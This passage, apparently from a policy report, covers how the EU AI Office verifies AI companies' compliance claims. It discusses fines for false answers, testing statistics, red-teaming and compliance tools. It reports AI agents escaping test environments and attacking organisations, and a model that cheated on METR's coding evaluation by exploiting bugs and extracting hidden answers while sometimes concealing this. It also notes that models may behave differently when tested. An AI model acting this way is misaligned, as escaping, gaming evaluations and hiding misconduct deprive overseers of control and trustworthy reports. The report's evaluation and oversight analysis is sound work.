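The companies in the other group had not published a summary of their training content or joined the informal dialogues. The AI Office asked them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Mondaq reports that this group alone included more than 30 companies, but according to Boursorama and Borak, the Commission's spokesman used that figure for both subjects together. He did not name the recipients, which Borak says were in the US, Europe and Asia.

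A missing summary is about the easiest breach for a regulator to establish. An official can look for the document, check when the company released its model, and see whether the 2027 deadline for older models applies. Showing that an existing summary is incomplete is harder. To show that Calder had trained Tern on a book collection it did not list, the Office would need access to the training data, a witness, or passages in Tern's output that point to the collection.

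Some of Calder's answers about security are also easier to check than others. If Calder says that outside experts tested Tern for six weeks, the Office can ask for the contract and the report, then call the experts. A claim that nobody could steal Tern's weights is harder to check, because the Office can read the security policy and still not know whether a determined intruder would succeed.

### What a false answer costs

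Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a recipient about whether it must reply. According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system the Office supervises, although it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. Calder could therefore ignore such a letter about its chat app. But under Article 91, as published by the European Commission, a model provider "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine.

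Incomplete answers carry the same maximum fine as false ones, so a company also risks a penalty if it answers truthfully but omits unfavourable information. The Commission has to establish that the breach was intentional or negligent. Calder would have a defence if a careful engineer had miscounted its test runs, but not if its managers had run the biological-weapons tests six times and chosen to disclose only the best result. The Office could punish that omission only if it found out about the other five runs.

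Article 91 attaches the warning about fines to formal requests, but not to compliance dialogues. What Calder says in a dialogue may be just as important, so the Office has a reason to repeat its most important questions in a formal written request.

### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said the Commission sent the questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission approached the companies in October.

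The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Uuk adds that the Commission asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that, according to officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before making them public. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, is that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

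Fines for false statements do little about that kind of gap, because Calder cannot report an escape that its monitoring missed. Regulators could learn more by asking what share of agent runs Calder logs, how long it keeps the logs, and who reads them. A report of no incidents is very weak evidence if Calder logs only a tenth of its runs.

The French technology site KultureGeek reported in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

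Proceedings would face a dispute over whether the Act applies to models still being tested. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The Article 55 duty to assess risks from a model's development, which KultureGeek cites, would support the Commission's position.

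Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, the most useful documents will be the ones each company wrote before the tests began. A risk assessment from June that considered how agents might reach the internet and described precautions against it would be much better evidence than an explanation written in November.

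### Self-declaration and whistleblowers

The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November objected to this reliance on self-declaration, and the structure of the Code largely supports their objection. Calder assesses Tern, decides whether the risk is acceptable and writes the report that the AI Office reads. Company records would help greatly in verifying claims about computing use, but somebody has to run the model to verify test results.

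The Office also cannot count on receiving the same documents from every company. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, but X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. A company that has not signed can present its evidence in its own way, which makes comparison harder.

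The reply to the critics is that a false declaration can be expensive. The expected cost depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that Calder, which faces a maximum fine of €600 million, could earn an extra €100 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing Tern early. If it expects a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million, so lying is profitable. At a 30% chance, the maximum expected fine is €180 million, which is more than the extra earnings. An actual fine might be far below the maximum, but lost customers and a possible ban would add to the cost.

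Insiders can help regulators find withheld evidence more than further reading of a company's documents can. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that when enforcement began, the Commission opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says submissions are confidential. An engineer at Calder could use the whistleblower tool to report that the company had run its biological-weapons tests six times, and say where to find the five sets of logs it had not disclosed. She would not have to prove this, because the AI Office could then request those specific logs.

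Confidentiality protects her less if only four people knew about the runs, since Calder could guess who had talked. The tool also depends on somebody having noticed a problem, so it would not have helped with an escape that nobody at the company had seen.

The bank that built its customer service assistant on Tern receives Calder's documentation and sees Tern working every day, so it may notice that the two do not match. Article 89 gives such companies the right to complain to the AI Office, according to Mondaq. A complaint does not prove that Calder broke the law, but a well-supported one can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry and send a formal request. The bank might still hesitate to complain because it depends on Calder for the model.

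## Evidence from testing and red-teaming through an interface

Calder's documents show that the company reported a score of 40% on its hacking tasks, but somebody has to run Tern to find out whether the score is right. Outside evaluators usually do this through an API, while the model stays on the company's computers. They may measure Tern's success rate on a fixed set of tasks, which gives a score with a margin of error, or red-team it, which gives a list of failures without one.

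### From a risk to a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes public bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It covers tests that software can score, and many of its practices also apply to tests of agents.

Suppose Calder hires an evaluator to test Tern's hacking ability. She starts by choosing a risk. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) lists four that every signatory must consider:

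- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

"Large-scale cyberattacks" is too broad to test, so she narrows it to whether Tern can take over a small company's network without human help. She writes down the question, the scoring rule and the planned analysis before she receives access, a practice called preregistration. Otherwise she could pick whichever rule gave the most striking result, perhaps without noticing.

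She then turns the question into tasks. She cannot let Tern attack a real company, so she needs exercises that simulate an attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many such steps. Existing exercises save time, but they are little use if every leading model already scores close to 100%, and Tern's score will be too high if the answers were in its training data. She also needs a human comparison, such as how long a skilled person takes, to judge whether a score is impressive.

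The third step is elicitation. Tern might fail because an instruction is ambiguous or because it has too little time to reason, so the evaluator tries different prompts, tools and settings. If she does this on the tasks used for the final score, she may choose a prompt that happens to suit those tasks, which would inflate the score. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, she might use 4, 146 and 50.

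Next, she runs the 50 remaining tasks and scores the results. A program can check whether Tern found the hidden text. She may use another language model to grade essays, after comparing a sample of its marks with human marks. She runs each task several times because the same prompt can produce different outputs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. She also has to decide how to combine the attempts. If Tern has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, its average score is 20%. If she counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

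Finally, she compares the score with a threshold. Calder promised extra safeguards if Tern solved more than half the tasks. Suppose Tern solves 20 of the 50, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), about 6.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The score is below the threshold, but the true success rate could still be above it. More attempts at the same 50 tasks would not remove this uncertainty, because much of it comes from which tasks she happened to use. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in a score.

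A regulator can ask Calder for a record of each of these choices, but has no settled standard to judge them by. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". This makes it harder to enforce the EU AI Act's requirement for standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

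### Ten attempts at a simulated network

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". The model had to complete 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

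These three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough idea of how reliably. If the ten attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer at a true rate of 65%.

The width of this interval matters because an attacker can try more than once. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 29% at the bottom of the interval and over 99% at the top. A regulator who only needs to know whether the attack is possible could stop after the first success, but enforcing a rule such as "no more than one success in five" would require far more than ten runs.

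Small samples also make models hard to compare. The AI Security Institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of success on each attempt, they would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides further evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had not completed it.

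The institute also notes that, unlike a real company's network, its range had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once it has access to them. It does not claim that the model could attack well-defended ones. More runs on the same range would narrow the interval but would not show whether it could.

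### Scoring a model that cheats

The scoring rule can matter even more than the number of attempts. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). This is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

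GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
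|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

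METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. An outside evaluation can therefore depend on the company's own evidence for its main conclusion. A regulator that treated METR's conclusion and OpenAI's scores as independent findings would count some of the same evidence twice.

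If Calder's framework required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 50 hours, results like these would put Tern below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. A regulator can prevent a dispute by making Calder state its scoring rule before the test. The regulator should also ask for the results under other reasonable rules, since the best rule depends on the risk. For example, an attempt to break out of a coding test may be good evidence of hacking skill even though it is a poor measure of programming skill.

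### Why tests miss abilities

A false negative is a test result that misses an ability the model has. Weak elicitation is a common cause. Suppose Tern could solve 60% of the hacking tasks but refuses a third of them because of its safety training. If it refuses hard and easy tasks equally often, its score will be 40%, and Calder will report that Tern is below the 50% threshold. The evaluator could detect this by reading the failed runs, because a refusal usually looks different from a botched attempt.

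She could also ask for a version of the model without safety training and for its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Charnock and colleagues explain that this reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal from a real limit on ability. METR received the chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version of the model. Deeper access can reveal abilities that prompting alone does not.

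The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, and to give the model tools and software like those it is likely to have when deployed. In *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares company practice with this standard. It notes that Anthropic used flexible limits on the amount of text Claude Sonnet 4.5 could process in cyber tests, and reported some weapons-related results from the best of five attempts. A regulator can check that a company took such steps, but will find it harder to establish that they match what a well-funded attacker would do.

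Elicitation also includes how much computing evaluators allow. The AI Security Institute limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, and the institute expected a higher limit to improve its results. The score of 3 in 10 therefore applies to that limit, and an attacker who uses more tokens may do better.

Short testing windows make all these problems worse. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. If Calder gives its evaluator five days, she might spend the first connecting to Tern and the next two finding and fixing a fault in her scoring program. She would then have two days to run the tasks and no time to find out why Tern failed. However, longer windows can delay a release,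 and Calder may change Tern so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

The software around the model can also hide an ability. Tern may do badly because the evaluator's software cuts off long documents, uses the wrong message format or runs a compressed copy of the model. The International Network advises evaluators to compare a small sample of results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. This can catch a faulty setup, but it is less useful when the evaluator is trying to verify the developer's score, because if she keeps adjusting her software until her result matches Calder's, she has not checked Calder's figure independently.

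A model may fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the skill in question. "Cooling Tower" tests attacks on the technology that runs industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The institute warned that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. A table that listed only "not completed" would not have shown where the model got stuck. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and better prompts or longer windows will not necessarily reveal the difference.

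### Red-teaming and the duty of adversarial testing

Evaluators who score a model want the same conditions in every run, while red-teamers change their approach as they learn more. Google's guidance for developers describes red-teaming as less structured than its "assurance evaluations". A group outside the development team runs those evaluations with closely controlled datasets and gives the developers only general findings. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, which would raise its score without making it safer.

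A human red team usually starts with an outcome that the company wants to prevent, such as Tern giving useful help with a cyberattack. The team needs experts in the subject as well as in language models, because a convincing answer about chemistry may be wrong and harmless. They try different approaches, record each one and repeat any success to see how reliable it is. They then grade how serious it is, report it to the company and test again after the engineers make a change.

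Automated red-teaming uses software to do much of this searching. One program, often another language model, writes test inputs, and a second program scores Tern's replies. The first program then uses the scores to select its next inputs. This system can make thousands of attempts overnight, but it will miss any failure the scoring program does not recognise. People are slower but can notice kinds of failure that nobody had thought to score. Many teams use people to find a new weakness and software to test how far it extends.

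Providers of models with systemic risk also use red-teaming to meet their duty of adversarial testing. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the purpose of that testing is "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so Calder would struggle to comply by red-teaming only for rude language, however thoroughly. Under Recital 114, part of the law's explanatory introduction, providers should evaluate their models, particularly before first placing them on the market. They can use "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which strengthens the case that internal testing can be enough.

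The Code is more specific about safeguards, requiring signatories to test how well they withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. This testing must be more thorough when the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards. If Calder argues that Tern is safe because it lacks hacking ability, most of the evidence will come from capability tests. If Calder instead argues that Tern can hack well but that its filters will stop criminals, the main evidence will be the red team's work on those filters.

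To check this, a regulator needs a detailed record of the red-teaming. It should include the version of Tern, the active safeguards, the testers' expertise, the hours they worked and their unsuccessful attempts. A list of ten failures looks the same whether they took 20 hours or 2,000 to find, but the longer search suggests much greater resistance.

### How much a clean result can show

Suppose an evaluator sends Tern 3,000 independent requests drawn at random from the ways people actually use it, and finds no harmful reply. The reasoning that turned 300 failed attempts into a bound of about 1% works for any number of tests. If each request has a probability p of causing a failure, the probability of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

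(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 100,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, but the tests do not rule out 100,000. An evaluator would need about 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

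The calculation assumes that the test results are independent. If the evaluator wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, she would have 3,000 prompts but might learn little more than she would from 100. In the worst case, when all 30 versions of a question always produce the same result, the bound is 3%. Calder could still truthfully report that Tern had passed 3,000 tests, so a regulator should ask how the evaluator created the prompts.

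The bound also applies only if the tests resemble real use. Even then, a low average failure rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from a determined criminal, and Tern's safeguards fail in half of those cases. A random sample of 3,000 uses has about a 74% chance of containing no criminal requests. In 100 million uses there would be 10,000 criminal requests and 5,000 failures, each of which helps someone who intends harm. The overall failure rate would still be only 0.005%, well within the evaluator's bound.

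Red-teamers avoid this problem by concentrating on hostile use, but they cannot apply the 3/n formula. They choose each attempt because they think it might succeed, and they learn from the previous one, so their attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of what attackers will do. A red team that fails 3,000 times has not shown that attackers will succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Someone with a different idea might succeed on the first attempt and then share the method with thousands of people.

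A success is much more informative. If the red team gets Tern to give dangerous help and can repeat the result, it has proved that the weakness exists in that version and setup. To check this, the regulator needs the logs, a way to reproduce the result and an expert who can confirm that the answer would really have helped, but it does not need to know how the team chose its attempts.

Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by comparing their findings. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in Tern and the other finds 10, of which 4 are the same. Biologists estimate animal populations from similar overlaps, and their simplest formula gives 12 × 10 / 4, or 30 weaknesses in total. The teams have found 18 different ones, which would leave about 12. But the formula assumes every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams found the easy ones,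 the true number is probably higher, so the estimate can justify further testing but cannot prove the search is complete.

### Whether red-teaming is for show

Critics have reason to suspect that companies use red-teaming to look responsible, because a company can choose friendly testers, restrict what they examine and decide which findings to publish. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, raises the broader question of whose interests red-teaming protects and who decides what counts as a failure. If Calder defines failure as an answer that would embarrass the company, its testers could do excellent work without ever looking for harm to people who do not use Tern.

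METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows both the problem and a reason not to dismiss such work. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of that review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under similar terms.

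In its published report, METR disclosed the record cheating rate, wrote that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and admitted that its own main measurement had failed. A purely cosmetic exercise would probably not have produced those findings. However, METR observed the cheating in what OpenAI had supplied as the final version, so this is not an example of a problem fixed before release.

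Earlier access for testers gives a company more opportunity to act on what they find. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. The US and UK government institutes were among those with early access. Testers with access to both can report a weakness in an early version and check whether it remains in a launch candidate. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that outside evaluations can help companies improve their safeguards. These cases are stronger evidence that outsiders find real weaknesses than that companies reliably fix them before release.

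A regulator can find out whether testing led to changes in a particular model by following individual findings from discovery to repair. Suppose Calder's records show that a tester reported a weakness on 3 May, engineers changed a filter on 10 May, and the tester could no longer reproduce the failure on 17 May. That is good evidence that the report led to a change. But if the tester repeated only her original prompt, the engineers may have blocked that wording without fixing the weakness. She should also try new versions of the attack and check that the filter has not started blocking harmless requests.

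## Compliance tools and benchmarks mapped to legal duties

An evaluator who tests Tern for one risk has to choose the tasks, the prompts and the scoring rule. A compliance tool makes many of these choices in advance for a whole law. Its makers turn each legal duty into a technical requirement and pick a test for it, and the tool reports the result next to the relevant article. A regulator can then see which duty each result refers to, but still has to check whether the test measures compliance with that duty.

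Many of these tools do not test anything. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them and found that eight were questionnaires and two were chatbots. If a Calder employee wrongly answers that Tern has strong defences against attack, a questionnaire cannot detect the error. Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, and the recommendations in the 48 resulting reports often restated the law instead of naming a next step. Across the 12 tools, coverage of the AI Act was most consistent for risk classification and lower for data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools may create a "false sense of compliance".

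### One duty, from the law to a score

COMPL-AI is one of the two tools in that study that analyse technical material. It is an open-source test suite for language models, which Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) presented in *COMPL-AI Framework*. It has 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks, by the count of Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*. Robustness passes through it in five steps:

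1. **The law.** Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk.
2. **The technical requirement.** Guldimann and colleagues combine these into "robustness and predictability", which they take to mean that a model keeps performing well when its input changes and does not contradict itself.
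3. **The tests.** One benchmark adds spelling errors, dialect and paraphrases to the exam questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Two others make small changes to a text that should change the answer. Two more check the model's answers for consistency.
4. **The score.** Each benchmark gives a number from 0 to 1, and the suite takes simple averages to produce a score for robustness, then for technical safety as a whole, then for the model.
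5. **The report.** The results appear under the legal principle and requirement they came from.

The first step requires judgement, because Article 15 does not apply to Tern on its own. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), only high-risk systems have a direct legal duty of accuracy. If a customer used Tern to screen job applicants, Article 15 would cover that system. Calder's own duty under Article 55 concerns systemic risks, and Tern's ability to cope with misspelled exam questions is weak evidence about those risks.

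The meaning of "robustness" is also unsettled. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's definition and related provisions are not specific enough without detailed standards. Guldimann and colleagues supply the missing detail from machine-learning research, which is reasonable, but another team could choose different tests and get a different score.

Their cybersecurity tests cover only part of the legal duty. Because they test the model in isolation, they measure whether hand-written prompts can make it break its instructions or reveal a secret. Article 55 also requires Calder to protect Tern against theft, but Tern could resist every prompt in the suite even if its weights were stored on a badly secured server.

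Guldimann and colleagues also chose to give each requirement equal weight in the overall average, because the Act does not rank them. In their 2024 results, Mistral-7B Instruct scored 0.40 for technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, raised by scores of 0.99 for privacy and 0.98 for societal and environmental well-being. A regulator who looked only at the overall score would miss the weakness. The Act also does not define what score counts as "appropriate", so the suite cannot supply a legal pass mark.

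A perfect score may only reflect a weak test. Every model that Guldimann and colleagues tested got a perfect score of 1 for protecting personal data, because the available benchmarks could not detect memorised data in any of them. Other requirements had no usable test. The researchers found no clear technical definition of corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and no adequate way to measure whether a model's explanations are true.

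The suite excludes from its averages any benchmark that could not be run. This is sensible for research but risky for compliance. If Tern would score 0.9 on each of four tests and 0.3 on a fifth, leaving out the fifth raises its average from 0.78 to 0.90. Incomplete runs are common, often for ordinary reasons. In the trials of *VERA* (2026), a newer dashboard for the AI Act, the developers had enough computing power to test only five of the twelve requirements scored by benchmarks. A regulator should therefore read the list of missing tests before the score.

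Some of the numbers may not be independent either, because Guldimann and colleagues copied certain scores for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus from technical reports or official evaluations. A regulator could not verify Calder's 40% with a dashboard that had copied the figure from Calder.

### AI Verify and the Configurator

AI Verify combines automated tests with checks on how a company governs its AI. Singapore's authorities launched it in May 2022 and released the code in June 2023, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Since May 2025 it has also covered generative AI. The foundation has mapped it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, according to its *Resource Library*. A process check can cover things that no benchmark measures, such as whether Calder has named someone to handle incidents, but an assessor still has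 to confirm that Calder's answer is true.

Singapore is also trying to supply the assessors. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox connects companies that build or use generative AI with specialist testers, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). In May 2026 the government announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. It was due to start by the third quarter, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

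The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator comes from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. Despite its name, it is software for organising and recording tests, mainly for use inside a regulatory sandbox. The three tools compare as follows:

| | COMPL-AI | AI Verify | Configurator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The text of the AI Act | A framework for governing AI | The needs of an EU regulatory sandbox |
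| Contents | A fixed set of language-model benchmarks | Automated tests and process checks | A catalogue of tests and checklists from different sources |
| Who picks the tests | The suite's makers | The user, from AI Verify's toolkit | The tester and provider; the authority can set a minimum |
| Main limit | Covers only what its benchmarks measure | No documented way to combine results from arbitrary outside tools | Early release with 10 integrated tools |

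Buscemi and colleagues designed the Configurator around 11 requirements. They drew these from the Act's articles on regulatory sandboxes, talks with authorities and their own work as testers. The software should:

- let the parties choose tests that suit the system
- accept results from outside tools
- give officials, testers and lawyers different views of the results
- have open-source code that anyone can inspect
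- let other developers add tests as plug-ins
- run on the provider's own computers when data cannot leave them
- control what each party can see
- generate reports automatically
- keep a tamper-evident log
- store all results in a shared data model
- protect itself against attack

The shared data model is a common format that stores each result with the system, the dataset, the test settings and any related legal requirement. Suppose one tool records that 18 of 100 attacks on Tern succeeded, another gives a resistance score of 0.82, and a reviewer writes "yes" on a checklist. With the data model, an official can search and compare these results without learning three file formats. But 82% resistance to crude attacks is still a different finding from 82% resistance to expert ones, even when both are recorded in the same column.

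The tamper-evident log lets an official detect changes to a record after someone has entered it. The software computes a hash of each record, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. It then combines the hashes in pairs. With four records, where H is the hashing function:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Suppose the regulator keeps a copy of the root. If Calder later edits the third record, h₃ changes, so h₃₄ and the root change too, and the root no longer matches the regulator's copy. This comparison works only if Calder cannot replace that copy. The regulator cannot use it to detect a result that was false when Calder entered it, or five bad runs that Calder never entered.

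Omission is also a risk when choosing tests. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who influences the selection has a conflict of interest, because it can make an assessment look favourable without misreporting anything. Their software lists the chosen tests in the report so that an authority can see which are missing. They leave open who should make the final selection.

### What the pilot tried and left out

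Buscemi and colleagues used part of the Configurator in a regulatory sandbox pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project. The pilot tested an Italian startup's chatbot, which helps organisations write data-protection assessments in English, French and Italian. The tests were StrongReject, a benchmark of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a custom test of how well the chatbot completed the assessments. StrongReject exposed a weakness, the startup added safeguards, and a second run showed what the paper calls "an observable improvement". EUSAIR attached the resulting report to its official exit report.

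This is good evidence that testing during development can lead to a repair, although the second run repeated the same benchmark.

The pilot used the shared data model, the dashboard and the report generator, but not the component that runs tests, the questionnaire that profiles a system, or the complete audit trail. The testers ran both tests outside the software and imported the results. The pilot generated no audit logs, so EUSAIR could not have used a log to check whether anyone had changed a result before it reached the report. Buscemi and colleagues present the pilot as evidence that the parts they used are feasible, and say that the rest still needs validation.

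The profiling step needs that validation most. A language model reads the questionnaire and writes the system's profile, which guides the choice of tests. In internal use, it sometimes assigned a system to the wrong sector or overlooked groups of people the system affected. Users can correct the profile, but if they miss a mistake, the system may get the wrong tests even if every later step works correctly.

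### How much of the Code the benchmarks cover

These tools can only use tests that already exist. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six well-known benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. The benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many to sort by hand, so the researchers used a language model. They tested three models against expert labels for a sample of 597 questions and used the one that agreed best to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

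On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance (one question can count towards both). Only 31 questions in the whole set tested hacking ability, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

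Prandi and colleagues then grouped the capabilities and tendencies under the Code's four systemic risks:

| Systemic risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The 88.2% figure overstates how well the benchmarks test manipulation. More than four-fifths of the questions used to test whether a model makes things up come from MMLU, where the model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the answer. Failing a geography question is poor evidence that Tern could manipulate voters.

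The low figures also need careful interpretation because Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading companies commonly reported, plus one newer test. They left out coding and mathematics, as well as specialist tests such as the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview. Their study shows that a company cannot cover the Code with popular public benchmarks, but it leaves open whether other tests can measure hacking ability. Counting questions also does not measure their quality, since evaluators may learn more from one realistic network attack than from a thousand exam questions.

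Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks chosen to match the four risks. For each item, the models received the original, four variations, and a version set in a realistic working situation. The originals did not count towards the score because they may have been in the models' training data.

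The dashboard can show a model's average score or its worst case, which takes the lowest score on each item. Switching to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points and changed the models' ranking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both averaged 72.4, but scored 35.8 and 50.3 in the worst case. Part of such a drop is arithmetic, because a model that gives a safe reply 90% of the time under each of five independent conditions will be safe under all five only 59% of the time. The worst case is still relevant to deliberate misuse, since an attacker can try several wordings.

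Rewriting a test can change what it measures. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Readers can also misjudge the result. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say their dashboard does not certify that a model is safe or compliant.

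### When the benchmark is wrong

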